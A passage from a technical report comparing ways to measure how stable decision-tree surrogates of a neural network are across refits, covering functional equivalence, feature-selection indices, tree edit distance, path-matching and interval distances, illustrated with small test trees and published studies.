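Pairing each path in tree A with each path in tree B gives nine pairs, four of which have different outputs. Two of these four require x1 to be both at most 0.5 and above 0.5, and the other two require the same of x2. No input can satisfy any of the four pairs, so the trees compute the same function.

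A and C also have four pairs of paths with different outputs, and no input can satisfy both paths in three of them. The fourth pair combines A's path to class 1 (x1 > 0.5 and x2 > 0.5) with C's first path to class 0 (x1 ≤ 0.55). An input with x1 = 0.52 and x2 = 0.8 satisfies both, so A and C are not equivalent.

The running time grows at most in proportion to the two trees' sizes multiplied together and then by the size of the smaller tree. Comparing two trees of 1,203 nodes took 3.7 seconds, and comparing two of 6,003 nodes took just under eight minutes. The test also handles several thresholds on one feature correctly, because it checks whether any value lies in both ranges.

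With a small addition, it can also measure agreement. Trees A and C disagree on the inputs that satisfy both A's path to class 1 and C's first path, which form the narrow strip containing 2.5% of all inputs. For any two trees, the probabilities of all the conflicting pairs of paths add up to 1 minus the trees' agreement, with no sampling error if the reference distribution is known.

### Every possible input, or only the data

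A and D are equivalent if x3 equals x1 in every possible input. If x3 can differ from x1, the test finds a conflict, for example when x1 and x2 are high and x3 is low.

Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, argue that explanations should ignore impossible inputs. If everyone who is pregnant is a woman, a reason that mentions both facts is longer than it needs to be. They therefore require two functions that agree on every possible input to have the same reasons for their outputs. This seems right if x1 and x3 record the same length in centimetres and inches. It is less convincing if the features only happened to match in the sample, because the network may receive inputs on which those features differ.

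Some researchers merge trees that give the same predictions on a data set. Nguyen, Hoffman and McCormick (2025), in *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning*, do this to choose which cases people should label next. They let near-optimal trees vote on each case and look for disagreement, so duplicates would make agreement look stronger than it is. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) similarly counts distinct patterns of predictions to measure the variety among good models. Matching predictions on the data are enough for these purposes, and for anyone who will use the surrogate only on similar inputs.

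Matching predictions on a sample are too weak a test of whether two refits describe the same function, and not only because of features like x3. A and C give identical predictions on any sample with no inputs in the strip where they differ. The chance that none of 100 random inputs falls in the strip is 0.975^100, or about 8%. For 1,000 inputs the chance is negligible, but two trees that differ only on a much smaller region could still match.

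Because A and B are strictly equivalent, they are a useful check on any structural measure. If a measure scores them below a perfect match, the difference must come from how the trees represent the function. Nguyen and colleagues make the related point that trees impose an order on features that have no natural order. That order is worth measuring if someone will carry out the tests in sequence, as with the scan and the questionnaire, but it is mostly noise for someone who wants to know what the network computes.

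One way to treat trees that compute the same function as the same is to compare their minimal formulas, which makes A, B and E identical. But checking only whether the formulas match doesn't measure how much two functions differ. C disagrees with A on 2.5% of inputs and F disagrees with A on 50%, yet both count as different from A.

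## Agreement in features and splits

People who read a surrogate often want to know first which features the network relies on. To compare two refits on this point, one needs only the set of features that each tree tests. The Jaccard index divides the number of features that both trees use by the number that at least one of them uses. For feature sets S and T,

J(S, T) = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|

A and B both use x1 and x2, so their index is 1. It is also 1 for A with C, E or F, although F gives the opposite output from A on half of all inputs. A and D use three features between them and share only x2, so their index is 1/3. In the lymphography example, the smaller tree's four features are all among the larger tree's eight, so the index is 0.5, which is quite high for two trees with only one path in common.

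### How many features there were to choose from

Large feature sets overlap even when they are chosen at random. Two sets of nine features drawn at random from the same ten share at least eight, and their Jaccard index averages 0.82. For sets of one feature each, the average is 0.1.

Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, corrects for this in the same way as kappa does for outputs. Suppose each tree uses k of the n available features, and r of them are the same. Each feature in the first set has a chance of k/n of also being in a random second set, so the expected overlap is k²/n. The index is the excess over this, as a share of the largest possible excess:

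(r − k²/n) / (k − k²/n) = (rn − k²) / (k(n − k))

If two trees use five features each and share three, their Jaccard index is 3/7, or 0.43, however many features were available. Kuncheva's index corrects for the overlap expected by chance, so it depends on that number. With ten features available, two random sets of five would share 2.5 on average, and the index is 0.20. With 100 available, they would share 0.25 on average, and the index is 0.58.

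The index therefore depends on which features count as available. Adding features that no tree would ever use, such as pixels that are black in every image, raises the index without making the trees more alike. It seems safer to count only features that vary in the sample. The index can also behave oddly with very few features. If only x1, x2 and x3 are available, two sets of two features must share at least one, so A and D have the smallest possible overlap and score −0.5. With ten features available, they would score 0.375. If x1 and x2 were the only features, A and B would both use every feature, and the index would be undefined.

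Kuncheva's index requires sets of equal size, but refitted trees often use different numbers of features. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, checked 15 published measures against five requirements, including a fixed maximum and a correction for chance, and found none that met all five. Their own index works for any number of refits and for sets of any size. If a share p of M refits use a feature, the variance of its selection is

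s² = M/(M − 1) × p(1 − p)

This is 0 if every refit uses the feature or none does. With d available features and an average of k features per tree, the index is

1 − (average s² over all features) / [(k/d)(1 − k/d)]

The denominator is the average variance expected if each refit kept its number of features but chose them at random. When all the sets are the same size, the result equals the average of Kuncheva's index over all pairs of refits. Nogueira and colleagues prove that it is a form of kappa in which the refits are raters that mark each feature as used or unused. This lets them give confidence intervals, and they borrow a scale on which values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent. For the two lymphography trees, four of the 18 features appear in only one tree and have a variance of 0.5 each, so the index is 0.5.

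Philipp, Zeileis and Strobl (2016), in *A toolkit for stability assessment of tree-based learners*, introduce stablelearner, a software package that refits a tree many times and summarises its splits. In one example, they fitted a tree to predict which Titanic passengers survived, then refitted it on 500 bootstrap samples, which are drawn from the data with replacement.

| Feature | Refits that use it | Average splits per tree |
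|---|---|---|
| Gender | 100% | 1.64 |
| Class | 100% | 2.61 |
| Age | 99.2% | 2.29 |
| Fare | 92.0% | 1.72 |
| Siblings or spouses aboard | 78.6% | 1.12 |
| Port of embarkation | 55.6% | 0.68 |
| Parents or children aboard | 37.6% | 0.45 |

On average, two of these refits share 4.9 features and together use about 6.4. Random sets would share 4.5 features if they were the size of the average tree's, which uses 5.6 of the seven. Nogueira's index is therefore only 0.34, which is poor on the borrowed scale. The index is 0.95 for the iris example in the package's manual, *Stability Assessment for Tree Learners*, where the two petal measurements appear in 98% and 96% of refits and the two sepal measurements in none.

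Every refit on the Titanic data uses gender and class, so the low figure shouldn't discourage anyone from claiming that these two features matter. The uncertainty is about the last three features. The selection frequencies in the table show this, so they are worth reporting alongside any index.

### Comparing trees position by position

Feature sets don't show where in the tree a feature appears. Briand (2008) studied this in a thesis on the radioactive contamination of crops. The setting resembles fitting a surrogate, because a simulation model could label as many cases as needed. Briand generated ten samples of 1,000 cases of contaminated lettuce and grew a tree from each. The trees had 6 to 14 leaves and misclassified 4.3% to 8.1% of test cases.

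Nine of the ten trees test the same feature at the root, the share of the fallout that plant leaves catch. At one of the two nodes below, six trees test the amount of fallout, three test the time between fallout and harvest, and one tests the share caught. Two trees picked at random from the ten therefore test the same feature at the root with probability 36/45 (0.80) and at the lower node with probability 18/45 (0.40).

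The thresholds also vary, from 0.09 to 0.22 at the root and from 3,099 to 9,908 becquerels per square metre for the six thresholds on the amount of fallout. This was a practical problem for Briand, who wanted to turn the rules into recommendations for use after a nuclear accident. Briand attributes the variation to the small number of cases that reach the lower nodes. Larger samples would help, but if two trees have different roots, the nodes in the same position below them receive different inputs, so there is little reason to expect the same test.

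Several measures combine the comparisons at all positions into one number. Shannon and Banks (1997), in *A Distance Metric for Classification Trees*, base theirs on the amount of rearrangement needed to make two trees' structures identical. Sies, Van Mechelen and Meers (2023), in *C443*, write this distance as a weighted count of the root-to-leaf paths that occur in only one of the trees. A path is the ordered list of features and sides, without thresholds, such as "x1 high, then x2 low". One possible weight is 1 divided by the path's length. A and B have no path in common. Each has one path of length 1 and two of length 2, so their distance is 2 × 1 + 4 × 1/2 = 4. A and D are also at distance 4, since all of A's paths mention x1 and all of D's mention x3.

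*Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (Sondag, Meinecke and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that counts the nodes where the features differ, with an optional penalty for depth. The two versions can rank the same trees differently. A and B differ at two nodes, but A and D differ only at the root, so D is closer to A than B is by node count.

Researchers developed another measure for consolidated trees, which are grown in a way meant to stabilise their structure. A program draws many subsamples, finds the best split in each, and applies the most common choice to all of them before moving to the next node. The measure compares two trees from the root down and counts the positions where both test the same feature. It stops comparing a branch where the features differ or only one tree splits, and gives the mismatch more weight if the subtrees below are complex.

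These measures ignore thresholds. Briand, Ducharme and colleagues (2009), in *A similarity measure to assess the stability of classification trees*, published a measure that includes them, which Briand's thesis sets out in full. At each position, the similarity is 0 if the two trees test different features. If they test the same feature at thresholds t and u, it is

1 − |t − u| / (range of the feature)

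The similarity of the trees is a weighted average over all positions, and the user chooses the weights. Briand expects most users to give more weight to nodes near the root, but found that the weights made little difference for the contamination trees. A position where only one tree has a split counts as 0, and the classes at the leaves don't affect the similarity.

The table compares A with the other test trees, using equal weights for Briand's measure.

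| Compared with A | Jaccard index | Path distance (Shannon and Banks) | Matching nodes (consolidated trees) | Similarity (Briand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.975 |
| D | 0.33 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| E | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

B has the worst result on all three positional measures, although it computes the same function as A. F has a perfect result on all three, although its predictions agree least with A's. Briand suggests adding a term for the classes at the leaves, which would fix the problem with F but not the one with B.

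Dwyer and Holte criticised two earlier measures, Discrepant and Common, for reporting minimal stability whenever the roots differ, even if the trees are similar or identical everywhere else. D, for example, has a different root from A but the same second test. The count for consolidated trees has the same weakness, because it stops at the root and never reaches x2. Briand's measure continues past the root, so it gives D half the maximum score. B still mismatches A at both positions, because its tests are in reverse order. Sondag and colleagues object for this reason to any distance that separates trees differing only in the order of their splits.

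The order of the splits matters to people who carry out the tests in sequence. Briand wanted simple, hierarchical rules because people in an emergency have to decide what to find out first. If a tree splits first on the amount of fallout, they will start with a different measurement than if it splits first on the plants' leaves.

### Splits without their positions

Philipp and colleagues argue that one should examine the stability of the splits rather than of the whole tree. Their original Titanic tree splits first on fare, while a tree from one bootstrap sample splits first on gender, so comparing only the roots would show no agreement. Yet both trees split fare at 23.05 and age at 4, and both separate first class from second and second from third.

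The stablelearner package therefore records which features each refit uses, how often, and at which thresholds, wherever in the tree they occur. A and B are identical by this comparison, because each splits x1 once at 0.5 and x2 once at 0.5. C differs from them in one threshold, D differs in one feature, and E has an extra split on x2. However, the summary doesn't record which inputs reach a split. A tree that splits the low half of x1 on x2, instead of the high half, would have the same summary as A, and F does too.

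Histograms of the thresholds show how widely they vary across refits. In the Titanic refits, the age thresholds cover the whole range of possible values, and no single value appears in most refits. The fare thresholds also vary widely but have three distinct peaks, two of which match the original tree's two thresholds. Philipp and colleagues conclude that age definitely matters for survival but that its exact thresholds should not be overinterpreted.

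They attribute the difference to the shape of the underlying relationship. A tree can capture a sudden step with one split, but it needs several to approximate a smooth slope, and the exact position of those splits matters less. To show this, they simulated 500 noisy observations of each kind of relationship. When the outcome jumped at 0.5, most refits recovered that threshold. When it rose steadily from 0 to 1, the thresholds covered almost the whole range.

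If a feature is uniform between 0 and 1, and the program chooses the cut that lowers the variance of the outcome most, the best first cut is at 0.5 both for an outcome that steps up at 0.5 and for one that rises in a straight line. Moving the cut to 0.4 loses a third of that reduction for the step but only 4% for the straight line, so a little noise can move the cut when the outcome rises steadily.

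For a surrogate, widely spread thresholds may mean that the network's output changes gradually with the feature, so that no single threshold would describe it well. A histogram of thresholds can also be spread out when the refits are identical. If every refit splits a feature at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, for example, the histogram has three peaks. The average number of splits per tree helps to distinguish this case from instability.

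Any comparison of thresholds also needs a scale. Dwyer and Holte treat two thresholds as equal if they differ by less than a chosen percentage of the feature's range. A and C match with a tolerance of 10% but not with 1%. Briand's measure has no cut-off, but it also uses the range, which can mislead when a few values are extreme. If incomes go up to a million, thresholds of 20,000 and 40,000 differ by only 2% of the range, though much of the population may fall between them. Briand mentions using the share of cases between the two thresholds instead, which avoids this problem. For A and C, both versions give 0.05 because x1 is uniform.

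### Features that can replace each other

Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Region compatibility based stability assessment for decision trees*, attribute the instability of trees to near-ties among many candidate features. Correlated features make this worse. Once a tree has split on x1, a split on x3 adds nothing, so the tree uses only one of them. *Stability of Filter- and Wrapper-Based Feature Subset Selection* describes the same problem in methods that choose whole sets of features. These methods leave out redundant features, so a slight change in the data can greatly change which features they choose. A low score for A and D is therefore partly due to the trees leaving out redundant features.

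Two concepts from CART, a standard tree-growing method, help to separate this case from others. A competing split is the one with the second-largest drop in impurity. A substitute split is the one that sends the most inputs to the same side as the chosen split. (It is usually called a "surrogate split", but this report uses "surrogate" in a different sense.) At A's root, the split on x2 is a competing split. It lowers the impurity as much as the split on x1, but sends only half of the inputs to the same side. The split on x3 is a perfect substitute, because it sends every input in the data to the same side as the split on x1. B therefore has a competing split at its root and D has a substitute, but root agreement doesn't measure this difference.

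The usual fix is to group correlated features before comparing the trees. If x1 and x3 form one group, A and D both use that group and x2, and their Jaccard index rises from 1/3 to 1. Grouping would also count the breast-cancer trees with radius at the root as agreeing with those that have perimeter there.

This assumes, most importantly, that the features are interchangeable for the purpose at hand. They are interchangeable if the claim is only about inputs like those in the data. But if the network uses x1 and ignores x3, D uses the wrong feature, and grouping hides the mistake. A and D agree on 75% of independently drawn inputs, so measuring agreement on those inputs would still show the difference.

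Grouping also requires a cut-off for how strong a correlation must be. If x has a correlation of 0.9 with y, and y has one of 0.9 with z, the correlation between x and z can be as low as 0.62. Linking features in chains can therefore put quite different ones in the same group. Comparing thresholds on different features, such as a radius and an area, also requires a common scale. The share of inputs below each threshold would work, provided the two features rise together.

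Grouping features also changes the correction for chance, because it leaves fewer candidates to choose from. With ten features available, merging x1 and x3 leaves nine groups, and Kuncheva's index for A and D rises from 0.375 to 1. With only the three features available, merging leaves two groups. Both trees use both groups, so the index is undefined.

Hamer and Dupont (2021) avoid fixed groups by weighting the selected features by their importance in the model. They report that this makes the stability estimate less prone to error when many features are highly correlated. For trees, the result would depend on the measure of importance. Gini importance changes with the order of the splits, so A and B might no longer count as a perfect match if it supplied the weights.

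### Counting the bootstraps

*Assessing Decision Tree Stability* (2024) builds a single stable tree instead of comparing pairs of trees, on the grounds that structural similarity is too elusive to quantify. At each node, the program draws bootstrap samples, records which feature each would split on, and chooses the most frequent one. The fewer bootstrap samples it needs to reach the stable tree, the more stable the method.

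The paper uses this to compare the Gini index, entropy, gain ratio and chi-square as criteria for choosing splits on ten data sets. Gain ratio, which divides the drop in entropy by the entropy of the split itself, was the most stable. But C4.5 uses gain ratio by default and still produced the two very different lymphography trees, so even the most stable of the four criteria does not guarantee similar trees in a small sample. Dwyer and Holte made C4.5 both more stable and more accurate with a fifth criterion, DKM, in experiments on active learning, where the program chooses which cases to label.

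The number of bootstraps needed depends mostly on how closely matched the best features are at each node. If one of two features is chosen in 90% of bootstraps, the majority among three bootstraps identifies it 97% of the time. If it is chosen in 55%, identifying it with 95% confidence takes about 270 bootstraps. At the root of A, where x1 and x2 are exactly tied, no number would be enough. The method would appear highly unstable there, although splitting on either feature leads to the same function.

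Voting on the feature does not determine the threshold. Briand describes an earlier method by Dannegger that also chooses each node's feature by a vote across bootstrap samples, then uses the median of the winning feature's thresholds. In a simulation with 500 cases, it lowered the average test error from 20% for ordinary CART trees to 6%. But when two distant thresholds on the same feature compete, the median can itself be unstable.

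All bootstrap samples are drawn from the same original sample, so models fitted to them can also agree because of a chance pattern in that sample. Philipp and colleagues warn that resampling only mimics drawing a new sample from the population. A surrogate can be refitted to a fresh sample for each vote, so the votes measure how often a true refit would choose each feature.

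## Distances between whole trees

Positional measures compare each node with the node in the same place in the other tree. An extra split near the root moves everything below it down a level, so these measures can miss large parts that the two trees share. A distance between whole trees can still match those parts because it measures how much one tree must change to become the other.

### Counting edits

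Tree edit distance is the smallest total weight of any series of edits that turns one tree into the other. Each edit has a weight and deletes a node, inserts a node or changes a node's label. Deleting a node moves its children up to its parent, and inserting one can place it between a parent and some of its children. *Pattern Matching in Trees and Strings* (2007) traces the version for ordered trees, where the order of a node's children matters, to work by Tai in 1979.

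For a decision tree, the simplest choice is to label each split with its feature and each leaf with its class, and to count every edit as 1. F is then at distance 1 from A, because only the first leaf needs a new label. D is also at distance 1, because the root must be relabelled from x1 to x3. E is at distance 2, because a split on x2 and another leaf must be inserted. C is at distance 0, because the labels leave out thresholds. If they included thresholds, C would be at distance 1, the same as D.

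B is at distance 2 from A, because no single edit can exchange two nodes and so both splits need new labels. Paaßen (2018), in *Revisiting the tree edit distance and its backtracing*, explains this through mappings, which record which node of one tree becomes which node of the other. A mapping must preserve ancestry, so if x1 is above x2 in one tree and below it in the other, the mapping can't match both x1 to x1 and x2 to x2. The equivalent trees A and B are therefore farther apart than A and F, which disagree on half of all inputs.

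The standard way to find the cheapest edits is an algorithm that Zhang and Shasha published in 1989. It compares ordered lists of trees, since deleting a root can leave several trees behind. Let x be the root of the first tree in one list and y the root of the first tree in the other. There are three options:

1. Delete x, put its children in its place, and compare the result with the other list.
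2. Insert y, and compare the first list with what remains of the second once y is removed.
3. Turn the whole tree under x into the whole tree under y, and compare the remaining trees in the two lists.

The distance is the smallest total among the options. When each list contains only one tree, the third option is to relabel x as y and compare their children. If one list is empty, the only option is to insert or delete everything in the other. The roots of A and F match, which adds nothing to the total and leaves two lists of children to compare. Relabelling the first leaf adds 1, and the subtrees under x2 are identical, so the distance between A and F is 1.

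The program stores the result of each smaller comparison and reuses it. For trees with m and n nodes, the running time is at most proportional to m²n². It is usually much less, because the exact bound depends on the trees' depth and number of leaves. A balanced tree with 15 decision nodes, the cap that Craven and Shavlik used, has 31 nodes and a depth of 4. Comparing two such trees takes on the order of 31² × 4², or about 15,000 steps.

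Later algorithms need only cubic time in the worst case. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponent to 2.9995 for integer costs of moderate size, using an algorithm that the AI model Claude discovered. The improvement matters for theory, but at 31 nodes it would save only about 0.2% of the steps, and computing time is no reason to avoid the distance for surrogates.

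### One edit, half the outputs

Wang and colleagues call structural stability a sufficient condition for semantic stability, arguing that structurally similar trees will give the same predictions. But they prove only that two identical trees have perfect agreement, and their theorem doesn't cover trees that are merely similar.

Trees that differ by a single edit can disagree on many inputs. A and F have the same features, thresholds and shape, and differ in one of five labels, yet they disagree on 50% of inputs. When one leaf changes its class, the disagreement equals the share of inputs that reach that leaf, so if a leaf receives 95% of inputs, changing its class changes 95% of predictions.

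Weighting each relabelling by the share of inputs that reach the node doesn't solve this. The distance becomes 0.5 for F, 1 for D and 1.5 for B. F is now the closest of the three, because every input passes through the root and only half reach the first leaf.

A weaker version of the claim holds. Suppose two trees differ only in their thresholds, with the same features in the same positions and the same classes at the leaves. They can then give an input different outputs only if it falls between the two thresholds at some node it reaches. If few inputs do, the trees agree on nearly all inputs. For A and C, 5% of inputs fall between the thresholds at the root, and the trees disagree on half of those.

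Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, describe structural stability as "upstream" of predictive stability. This fits the models they study better than it fits trees. Those models add up separate contributions from single features and pairs of features, and the proposed distance adds up the average squared change in each contribution. If the distance is small, the sum of the contributions can't have changed much either. Edit distance gives no such guarantee, because it counts labels and doesn't measure how far the outputs move.

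### Turney's objections and possible replies

Turney considered edit distance for decision trees in 1995 and rejected it, along with all other syntactic measures, which compare how two models are written down. He objected that such measures tend to be ad hoc and that they count logically equivalent models as different. They also depend on the representation, so each kind of model needs its own measure, and one can't compare the stability of a tree-growing program with that of a neural network.

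A tree distance can fairly be called ad hoc when the weights it gives to changes have no particular meaning, but someone who has to check each new tree can choose weights that do. Simmons, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Minimising changes to audit when updating decision trees*, consider models that a human expert, such as a clinician, must approve before use. They count the nodes in the new tree that the expert hasn't already approved. If a split's feature or threshold changes, every node below it also counts as new, because those nodes now receive different inputs.

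By this count, replacing A with F requires checking one node, and replacing it with E requires checking three. Replacing it with B, C or D requires checking all five, because the root has changed. The count treats moving a threshold from 0.5 to 0.55 the same as replacing the feature, which may seem harsh. When Simmons and colleagues compare their method with others, they use a different measure that gives partial credit for small changes. Their count still has a clear meaning, though it measures how much must be checked and not how important the changes are.

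They also use the count when growing the tree. Their program minimises the number of errors plus a penalty for each node and another for each changed node, deciding at every split whether to keep it or regrow that branch. On six data sets, with the suggested penalties, accuracy was a fraction of a percent lower than with complete retraining. This is useful for someone who maintains one approved tree. It would undermine a comparison of surrogates, because each refit would resemble the previous one by design, and the resemblance would be little evidence about the network.

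Dependence on the representation matters less if every refit is a tree, but the notation still has to be consistent. Suppose one program writes the root of A as "x1 ≤ 0.5" and another writes "x1 > 0.5", and their x2 splits differ in the same way. If both programs put the "yes" branch on the left, the second program's drawing of A is the mirror image of the first's. The edit distance between the two drawings is 4, which is larger than the distance between A and any other test tree.

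Logical equivalence is the most serious objection. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with two trees that they call logically equal despite an edit distance of 2. However, those trees test different features and match only in how they divide the cases in the data, so they are more like A and D. Trees A and B are a better example because they are predictively equivalent.

Turney considers such differences superficial, but they may not seem so to someone reading the trees. Turney remarks that users treat a learning program as an oracle, and that it is hard to trust an oracle whose answer changes radically when the question changes slightly. A user who receives A one week and B the next may well distrust the program, at least until learning that the trees are equivalent.

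An auditor would also have more to check. Simmons and colleagues note that one incremental program may reorder a tree's splits to put the most informative one on top, even when this doesn't improve accuracy. A low edit distance is therefore a reasonable goal for someone who cares about what the reader sees. But it is poor evidence about what the network computes, and Turney's objection still applies to that use.

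### Matching paths

Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, make the same objection to edit distance but still want to compare structure. They treat a tree as a collection of paths, one for each leaf. A path consists of a lower and an upper limit on every feature, plus the class at the leaf. A feature that the path doesn't test keeps its full range. Like a rule, a path doesn't record the order of the tests.

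The calculation has four steps. The first is to measure the distance between two paths p and q. For numerical features it is

d(p, q) = Σ (|u_p − u_q| + |l_p − l_q|) / (2 × range) + λ if the classes differ

where u and l are the upper and lower limits on a feature, and the sum runs over all features. For a feature with categories, the distance is the share of categories that one path allows and the other doesn't. The user chooses λ, the weight on the class. Bertsimas and Digalakis suggest 2D, where D is the maximum depth of the trees, so λ is 4 for the test trees.

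Next, each path gets a weight, which is used only if the path has no partner. The weight is the sum, over the features that the path restricts, of the share of each feature's range that the path still allows. The path x1 ≤ 0.5 has a weight of 0.5, and the path x1 > 0.5 and x2 ≤ 0.5 has a weight of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

The third step is to pair each path in the smaller tree with a different path in the larger one. Each path left over in the larger tree adds its weight to the total, and the program finds the pairing with the lowest total. This is a standard matching problem that computers solve quickly. Finally, one divides the total by 2^D × (2D + λ), an upper limit on the distance between two trees of depth D. For the test trees, this limit is 4 × 8 = 32.

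A and B share the path to class 1, so the distance for that pair is 0. A's path x1 ≤ 0.5 pairs best with B's path x2 > 0.5 and x1 ≤ 0.5. These differ only in the lower limit on x2, which is 0 in A's path and 0.5 in B's, so their distance is 0.25. The remaining two paths differ only in the lower limit on x1, which is 0.5 in A's path and 0 in B's, so their distance is also 0.25. The total distance is 0.5, or 1.6% after scaling.

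The distance between A and B is therefore not zero even when the order of the splits is ignored. Their paths differ because A has one leaf for the whole left half of the square and B has one leaf for the whole lower half. The distance is zero only when the two orders produce the same paths. For example, if E tested x2 at the root and x1 on both sides below it, it would divide the square into the same four quarters. Its edit distance from the original E would be 3, but its path distance would be 0.

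Between trees A and C, one limit differs by 0.05 in each of the three pairs of paths. Each pair adds 0.025 to the distance, and the scaled total is 0.2%. Between A and D, every path restricts x1 in one tree and x3 in the other, which adds 0.5 per pair, for a scaled total of 4.7%. A and F differ in one class, which adds 4, for a scaled total of 12.5%.

E has one more path than A. Two of its paths match A's exactly, a third path adds 0.25 to the distance, and the leftover path adds its weight of 1. The total is 1.25, or 3.9%. E is almost 17 times as far from A as C is, although C changes some outputs and E changes none.

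The path weight can also be larger for leaves that receive fewer inputs. Bertsimas and Digalakis intend it to capture how much of the feature ranges a path covers, but it adds up the share of each feature's range, and the fraction of inputs that reach a leaf depends on the product of those shares. A's first leaf receives half of all inputs and has a weight of 0.5, while each of the other two receives a quarter and has a weight of 1.

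The weight also doesn't depend on the leftover path's class. Suppose E output class 1 when x1 is low and x2 is high. It would then disagree with A on a quarter of inputs, but its distance from A would still be 3.9%. The distance between this version and the original E is 12.5%, more than the 7.8% sum of their distances from A. This violates the triangle inequality, which requires that the distance between two trees not exceed the sum of their distances from a third. Bertsimas and Digalakis prove the inequality for trees with equal numbers of paths and say that other cases work similarly, but these three trees are a counterexample.

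### What a small percentage can hide

Bertsimas and Digalakis illustrated the distance with trees grown from the records of patients with sarcoma, a rare cancer, first using half of the training data and then all of it. With ordinary cross-validation, the first tree had a depth of 4 and used five features, the second had a depth of 2 and used two, and the distance between them was 11.21%. With a procedure designed for stability, both trees used the same features, one threshold moved by about 7% of its range, and the distance was 0.18%.

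The procedure grows many trees on half of the data and many more on all of it, then searches the second group for accurate trees that are close, on average, to the first group. Across six medical data sets, choosing the closest tree instead of the most accurate one reduced the average distance by 38%. The AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, fell from 0.80 to 0.76. The closest trees also had 22% fewer nodes, and since the distance is a sum over paths, some of the reduction in distance may come from their smaller size.

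The sarcoma distances put the two pairs in a sensible order, but 11.21% sounds small for trees that differ so much. Bertsimas and Digalakis tested the scale by randomly moving every threshold in a tree by up to 100% of its value, and by 50% on average. The mean distance from the original tree was only 12.5%. When they moved thresholds by at most 10%, the mean distance was 1.5%. They conclude that the upper limit used for scaling is conservative.

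Part of the reason is that, with numerical features and λ = 2D, moving thresholds alone can't raise the scaled distance above 25%. Two paths with the same tests can differ by at most D in their limits, while the scaling allows 4D per path. Changing the classes doesn't necessarily give a high figure either. If every leaf of A had the opposite class, the new tree would disagree with A on every input, but the best matching would have a total distance of 5, or 15.6% of the maximum.

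The percentage also depends on the maximum depth allowed. A and F are 12.5% apart with a maximum depth of 2, 3.1% apart with a maximum of 4, and about 0.01% apart with a maximum of 12, the largest that Bertsimas and Digalakis tried. Percentages are comparable only when the maximum depth and λ are the same, so both are worth reporting, along with the unscaled distance.

### Comparing intervals

Sondag and colleagues also represent each rule by an interval for every feature, but compare the intervals by their overlap. The distance between two intervals is 1 minus the ratio of the overlap's length to the longer interval's length. The distance between two rules is the average of these interval distances over all features. Each rule in the first tree is matched to the nearest rule in the second tree with the same class, or given a distance of 1 if there is none. The distance between the trees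 is the average of these distances over the first tree's rules.

This distance requires no class weight. It also needs no separate penalty for leftover paths, because several rules can have the same nearest rule. But the result depends on which tree comes first. The distance from A to E is 0.06, with one of three rules lacking an exact match, while the distance from E to A is 0.08, with two of four rules lacking one. Averaging the two directions would remove this asymmetry.

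The two methods also treat thresholds differently. Extending an interval from 0–0.1 to 0–0.2 doubles its width, so Sondag and colleagues' interval distance is 0.5, while the path method gives 0.05. Sondag and colleagues' distance is always 1 for intervals that don't overlap, but the path method distinguishes intervals that are close together from those at opposite ends of the range.

The table compares the measures when the available features are x1, x2 and x3. "Different outputs" is the share of inputs on which the trees disagree when the features are independent.

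| Compared with A | Different outputs | Edit distance | Nodes to check | Path matching | Interval distance from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0% | 2 | 5 | 1.6% | 0.11 |
| C | 2.5% | 0 | 5 | 0.2% | 0.03 |
| D | 25% | 1 | 5 | 4.7% | 0.33 |
| E | 0% | 2 | 3 | 3.9% | 0.06 |
| F | 50% | 1 | 1 | 12.5% | 0.17 |

Only path matching puts F farthest from A, and only because λ is large enough; with λ below 1.5, D would be farther. The interval distance puts D farthest because every rule in D has intervals for both x1 and x3 that differ from A's, while two of F's three rules match A's exactly.

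The interval distance also shrinks as the number of available features grows, because features that neither tree uses count as perfect matches. With 30 features, as in the breast-cancer data, the distance between A and B would fall from 0.11 to 0.01. Averaging only over features that at least one of the trees uses would prevent this. Sondag and colleagues designed the distance to group similar trees within one random forest, where every pair has the same number of available features, so the shrinkage doesn't affect which trees are closest. But it does affect comparisons of surrogate stability across data sets.

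## Overlap between rule sets

Someone who reads a surrogate as a list of rules may want to know how many of those rules a refit would find again. Counting them requires no edit weights and also works for surrogates that don't come from a tree.

### Rule sets that don't come from a tree

A tree gives one rule per leaf, so every input satisfies exactly one rule and the rules can appear in any order. Programs that fit rules directly don't guarantee this. *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms* (Margot and Luta, 2020) describes one such program, RIPPER. It starts with the smallest class, finds the best rule for it, and removes the cases that satisfy the rule. It repeats this on the remaining cases until it has covered the whole class, then moves on to the next one. Each later rule is fitted only to the cases that earlier rules left over, so a reader has to apply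 the rules in order.

Tree A can be written as the single rule "if x1 > 0.5 and x2 > 0.5, then class 1", with class 0 as the default for the three quarters of inputs the rule doesn't cover. It can also be written as two rules for class 0, "if x1 ≤ 0.5" and "if x2 ≤ 0.5", with class 1 as the default. These two rules overlap on the quarter of inputs where both features are low, which is harmless because they have the same output. If overlapping rules have different outputs, the set needs an order or some way to combine them.

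Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2019), in *SIRUS*, combine rules by averaging their outputs. Their program, also called SIRUS, grows a random forest and keeps the rules that occur in the most trees. Each rule has one output for inputs that satisfy its conditions and another for the rest. From data on Titanic passengers, SIRUS produced seven rules. For a second-class woman who paid £13 and had no parents or children aboard, the rules give survival rates between 35% and 95%, and SIRUS predicts their average, 64%.

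### Counting shared rules

The Dice–Sørensen coefficient is twice the number of shared rules divided by the total number of rules in both sets. For rule sets R and S,

Dice(R, S) = 2 × |R ∩ S| / (|R| + |S|)

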